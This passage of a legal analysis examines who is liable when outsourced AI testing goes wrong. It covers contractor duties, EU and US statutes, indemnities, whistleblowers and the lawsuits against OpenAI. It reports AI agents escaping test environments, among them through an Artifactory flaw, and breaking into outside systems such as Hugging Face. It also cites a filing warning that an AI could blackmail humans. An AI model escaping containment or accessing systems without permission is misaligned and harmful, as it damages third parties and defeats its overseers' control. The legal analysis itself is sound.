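The House of Lords rejected control as the test in *R v Associated Octel*. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that liability under the Act depends on whether the work is part of the client's business. If it is, the client must insist on whatever precautions are reasonably practicable, and can't blame the contractor alone if it doesn't. XpertHR's *Employers liable under HSW Act for risks caused by contractors* states that an employer cannot delegate this duty. Whether work is part of the business is a question of fact that the trial judge should have left to the jury, according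 to a summary of *Regina v Associated Octel Ltd*, but the Lords upheld the conviction because it was hard to see what evidence could have cleared the company.

A client gains nothing under this rule by looking away. Had RMC Roadstone's test survived, a company could have avoided prosecution by supervising less.

The dental wholesaler still could not rely on Octel, because the Act protects health and safety rather than business data, and nobody can sue for damages under section 3. Location also matters. Hoffmann suggested that repairing a machine at its manufacturer's factory would not normally be part of the owner's business, and a test on the tester's own machines looks rather similar. A prosecution is easier to imagine if a British developer ran the test on its own premises with a contractor's help, and the model disabled a hospital system that patients depended on.

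### Who the statutes reach

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that outsources work on its model is still the provider. The contractor doesn't become a provider unless it starts to offer a model itself or a customer's modification uses enough computing power to meet the threshold. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers. It doesn't require such an agreement with firms that test general-purpose models.

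Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a company that has a product designed or made by others can be liable as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer integrated the component into the product and this made the product defective. The maker can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. For example, if a firm supplies a faulty safety filter, a victim can claim from both the firm and the developer. If the filter failed because the firm followed the developer's specification, the firm has a defence.

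Labelled data is a harder case, and courts have not yet settled it. The directive covers intangible components, but according to its preamble, information isn't a product. A labelling firm could argue that it sold information that was never part of the finished software. An injured person could reply that the labels shaped the model as much as any line of code.

The directive wouldn't help the wholesaler, because only individuals can claim under it and the model was not on the market. It also excludes data used for professional purposes.

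| Law | Whom it reaches | Penalty or compensation | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Providers | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only if they are providers themselves |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products and components, and some importers and sellers | Compensation for the individual's loss | Yes, if they made a defective component |
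| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers the Act covers | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | No |

Only the state can enforce the penalties in the two American laws, so the wholesaler couldn't claim them. A contractor's mistake can still make a developer liable for a penalty. For example, if a developer promises in its safety framework to test every model offline and the firm it hires for testing doesn't do so, the developer has failed to follow its own framework.

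### What a contract can shift

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. If the testing firm had agreed to indemnify the developer for the firm's mistakes and the wholesaler won $10 million from the developer, the developer could claim that sum from the firm. But if the firm and its insurer could pay only $2 million, the developer would bear the remaining $8 million.

A contract can require the firm to buy more insurance, though suitable cover may be hard to find. The law firm Foley Hoag warns in an article on Mondaq that insurers wrote their cyber policies with human attackers in mind. It advises companies to check whether a policy excludes incidents involving AI, and whether it pays when the company's own AI breaks into someone else's systems. Anthropic warns investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover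 a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

A flow-down clause might require the testing firm to make its server company agree to block internet access and report any breach within a day. Each company can usually enforce only the contracts it has signed, so if the testing firm forgets to include these terms in the server company's contract, the developer has no contractual claim against the server company.

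Prompt notice may matter as much as an indemnity. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, points out in its analysis of the Irregular case that the company that caused an incident often holds the main records of it. The firm suggests that organisations check whether their contracts with model providers and testers require notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment and reach theirs. A third party like the wholesaler has no such contract, so the developer would need to commit in its own policy to warning anyone else the testing firm might harm.

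These clauses can't reduce what the companies owe to outsiders. The wholesaler never agreed to the testing firm's liability cap, so the cap doesn't limit its claim. The Product Liability Directive forbids terms that exclude or limit an injured person's rights. A developer can pay a contractor to draft an incident report for the AI Office, but if the report never arrives, the developer has broken the reporting rule. It may not be able to recover a fine from the contractor, since courts sometimes refuse to enforce an indemnity for a penalty, especially if the client broke the law deliberately.

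Anthropic told investors in a filing that its contractual limits on liability may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over autonomous agents, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The filing also leaves open whether the law treats an agent's action as a product, a service or something else. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* adds that customers might sue even if they had configured or supervised the agent. Companies list risks broadly in these filings, partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so the disclosure is evidence of legal uncertainty, not an admission of fault.

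### The lawsuits against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and wants damages and an order to stop the conduct. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

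The state's argument is about OpenAI's own decisions. It claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued in September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's position that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids "knowingly" accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, without permission. Intent could be difficult to prove. Foley Hoag's article makes the same point about the federal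 hacking law and suggests that negligence may fit the facts better, since nobody at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face.

LASST can answer part of this with a Californian law in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the law bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes one excuse but doesn't prove knowledge, and a developer can still argue that somebody else, such as a testing firm, was at fault.

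The court might never decide these questions. Hugging Face isn't a party to the case, so LASST has to show that it was injured itself. It says its staff took dozens of hours away from other projects to brief people about the incident. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

Florida asked a court for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. If the court granted this, OpenAI would legally need outside reviewers' approval to develop new models, and the reviewers' own liability for a bad approval would matter a lot more. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena in August.

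These cases may settle little about contractors, because OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test itself. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that the agents escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, a software tool in the test environment, and that OpenAI took the compromised installation offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. If that is right, OpenAI would find it hard to blame the tool, because it already had a warning. A lawsuit over one of the Irregular incidents would test the independent-contractor rule better, but none appears to be public.

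### Does the EU's research exemption cover testing?

The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, or possibly January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission itself says only that it is assessing the companies' answers to its requests for information. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the questions covered security, monitoring and external evaluation, so the inquiry includes the use of outside testers.

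The dispute is about when the AI Act begins to apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover an incident in a pre-release test. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

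The official's answer is appealing as policy, but it doesn't fit the text well, because a model that breaks out of a test hasn't obviously been put on the market. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on how a system performs, which describes a planned trial much better than an accident.

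The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* contrasts this article with the exemption. The word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A company could answer that the duty begins at release and then covers risks from how it developed the model. The Commission's case is easiest to make for a test of a model that was already on sale, because the exemption covers only what happens before a model goes on sale.

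For the hypothetical developer, the date of the test could therefore matter more than who made the mistake. If the exemption applies, neither company has broken the Act. Otherwise, the Commission can pursue the developer but not the testing firm.

### Contractors' staff who report dangers

Suppose an engineer at the testing firm notices the open connection before the test and her manager tells her to ignore it. Whether she can safely report it depends on where she works.

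The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the Commission has launched a reporting tool, as Fortune (2026) notes. The engineer can report directly to an authority. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers, so she shouldn't lose protection over an honest mistake about the research exemption.

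The directive forbids retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting and the early cancellation of a supply contract. It also protects companies connected with the whistleblower through work. A developer therefore couldn't lawfully punish the engineer by dropping her firm.

SB 53 is much narrower. It protects employees of a frontier developer whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer does that kind of work, but SB 53 doesn't protect her because she works for a contractor. California's general whistleblower law would protect her from her own firm if she reasonably believed she was reporting a breach of the law. But an open connection might be dangerous without being illegal, and that law doesn't stop the developer from ending the firm's contract.

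The European rules have gaps as well. A firm with fewer than 50 workers generally doesn't need an internal reporting channel, so the 30-person testing firm could legally operate without one. The directive doesn't normally protect someone who takes a concern to a private body such as METR. A labeller in Nairobi could send the Commission a report, but EU law would do little to protect her if her Kenyan employer then dismissed her. Developers could protect some of these people through contracts that forbid retaliation throughout the supply chain and give contractors' staff access to the developer's reporting channel.

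### One company liable, or each for what it controls

Nuclear law offers a model for making one company liable. Under the main international conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if a supplier caused it. The operator has to carry insurance, and victims can't sue the supplier. As a result, victims know whom to sue, and suppliers don't each have to insure against a disaster that would bankrupt them.

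The argument is strong for AI testing because a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can hire a firm with a few dozen employees to handle a dangerous model. If small testing firms had to pay for all the harm the model caused, many would probably stop offering the riskiest tests. A developer that had to pay for all its contractors' mistakes would also choose and check them more carefully.

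But if the developer always pays, the contractor has less reason to test its connections, and the developer will want more control over its testers, which could threaten their independence. The developer's ability to pay is also limited. Kierans and colleagues point out that American law caps liability for nuclear accidents at the insurance available, although the damage from an accident has no such cap.

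Dividing liability by control seems fairer, and a judge did something close to this after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. But the injured party can lose out when one company can't pay its share. If the developer was 40% at fault for the wholesaler's $10 million loss and the testing firm 60%, and each was liable only for its own share, the developer would owe $4 million and the firm $6 million. If the firm had only $2 million, the wholesaler would recover $6 million of its $10 million loss, even though the wholesaler did nothing wrong.

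A better approach would separate the wholesaler's claim from the division of the loss between the two companies. The developer would pay the full $10 million, then recover part of it from the testing firm according to what each controlled, up to a limit the firm can insure. With a $2 million limit, the developer would end up paying $8 million. The limit shouldn't apply if the firm lied about its tests or ignored a known fault. This would give the firm a reason to be careful without letting a single error put it out of business.

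The companies can already agree to the second half of this rule by contract. The first half would need a change in the law in most places, because the wholesaler now has to prove the developer's own fault or fit its claim into an exception. A small developer might be unable to pay, so the rule would work properly only with compulsory insurance. Anthropic's filing suggests that insurers may not be ready to sell enough of it.
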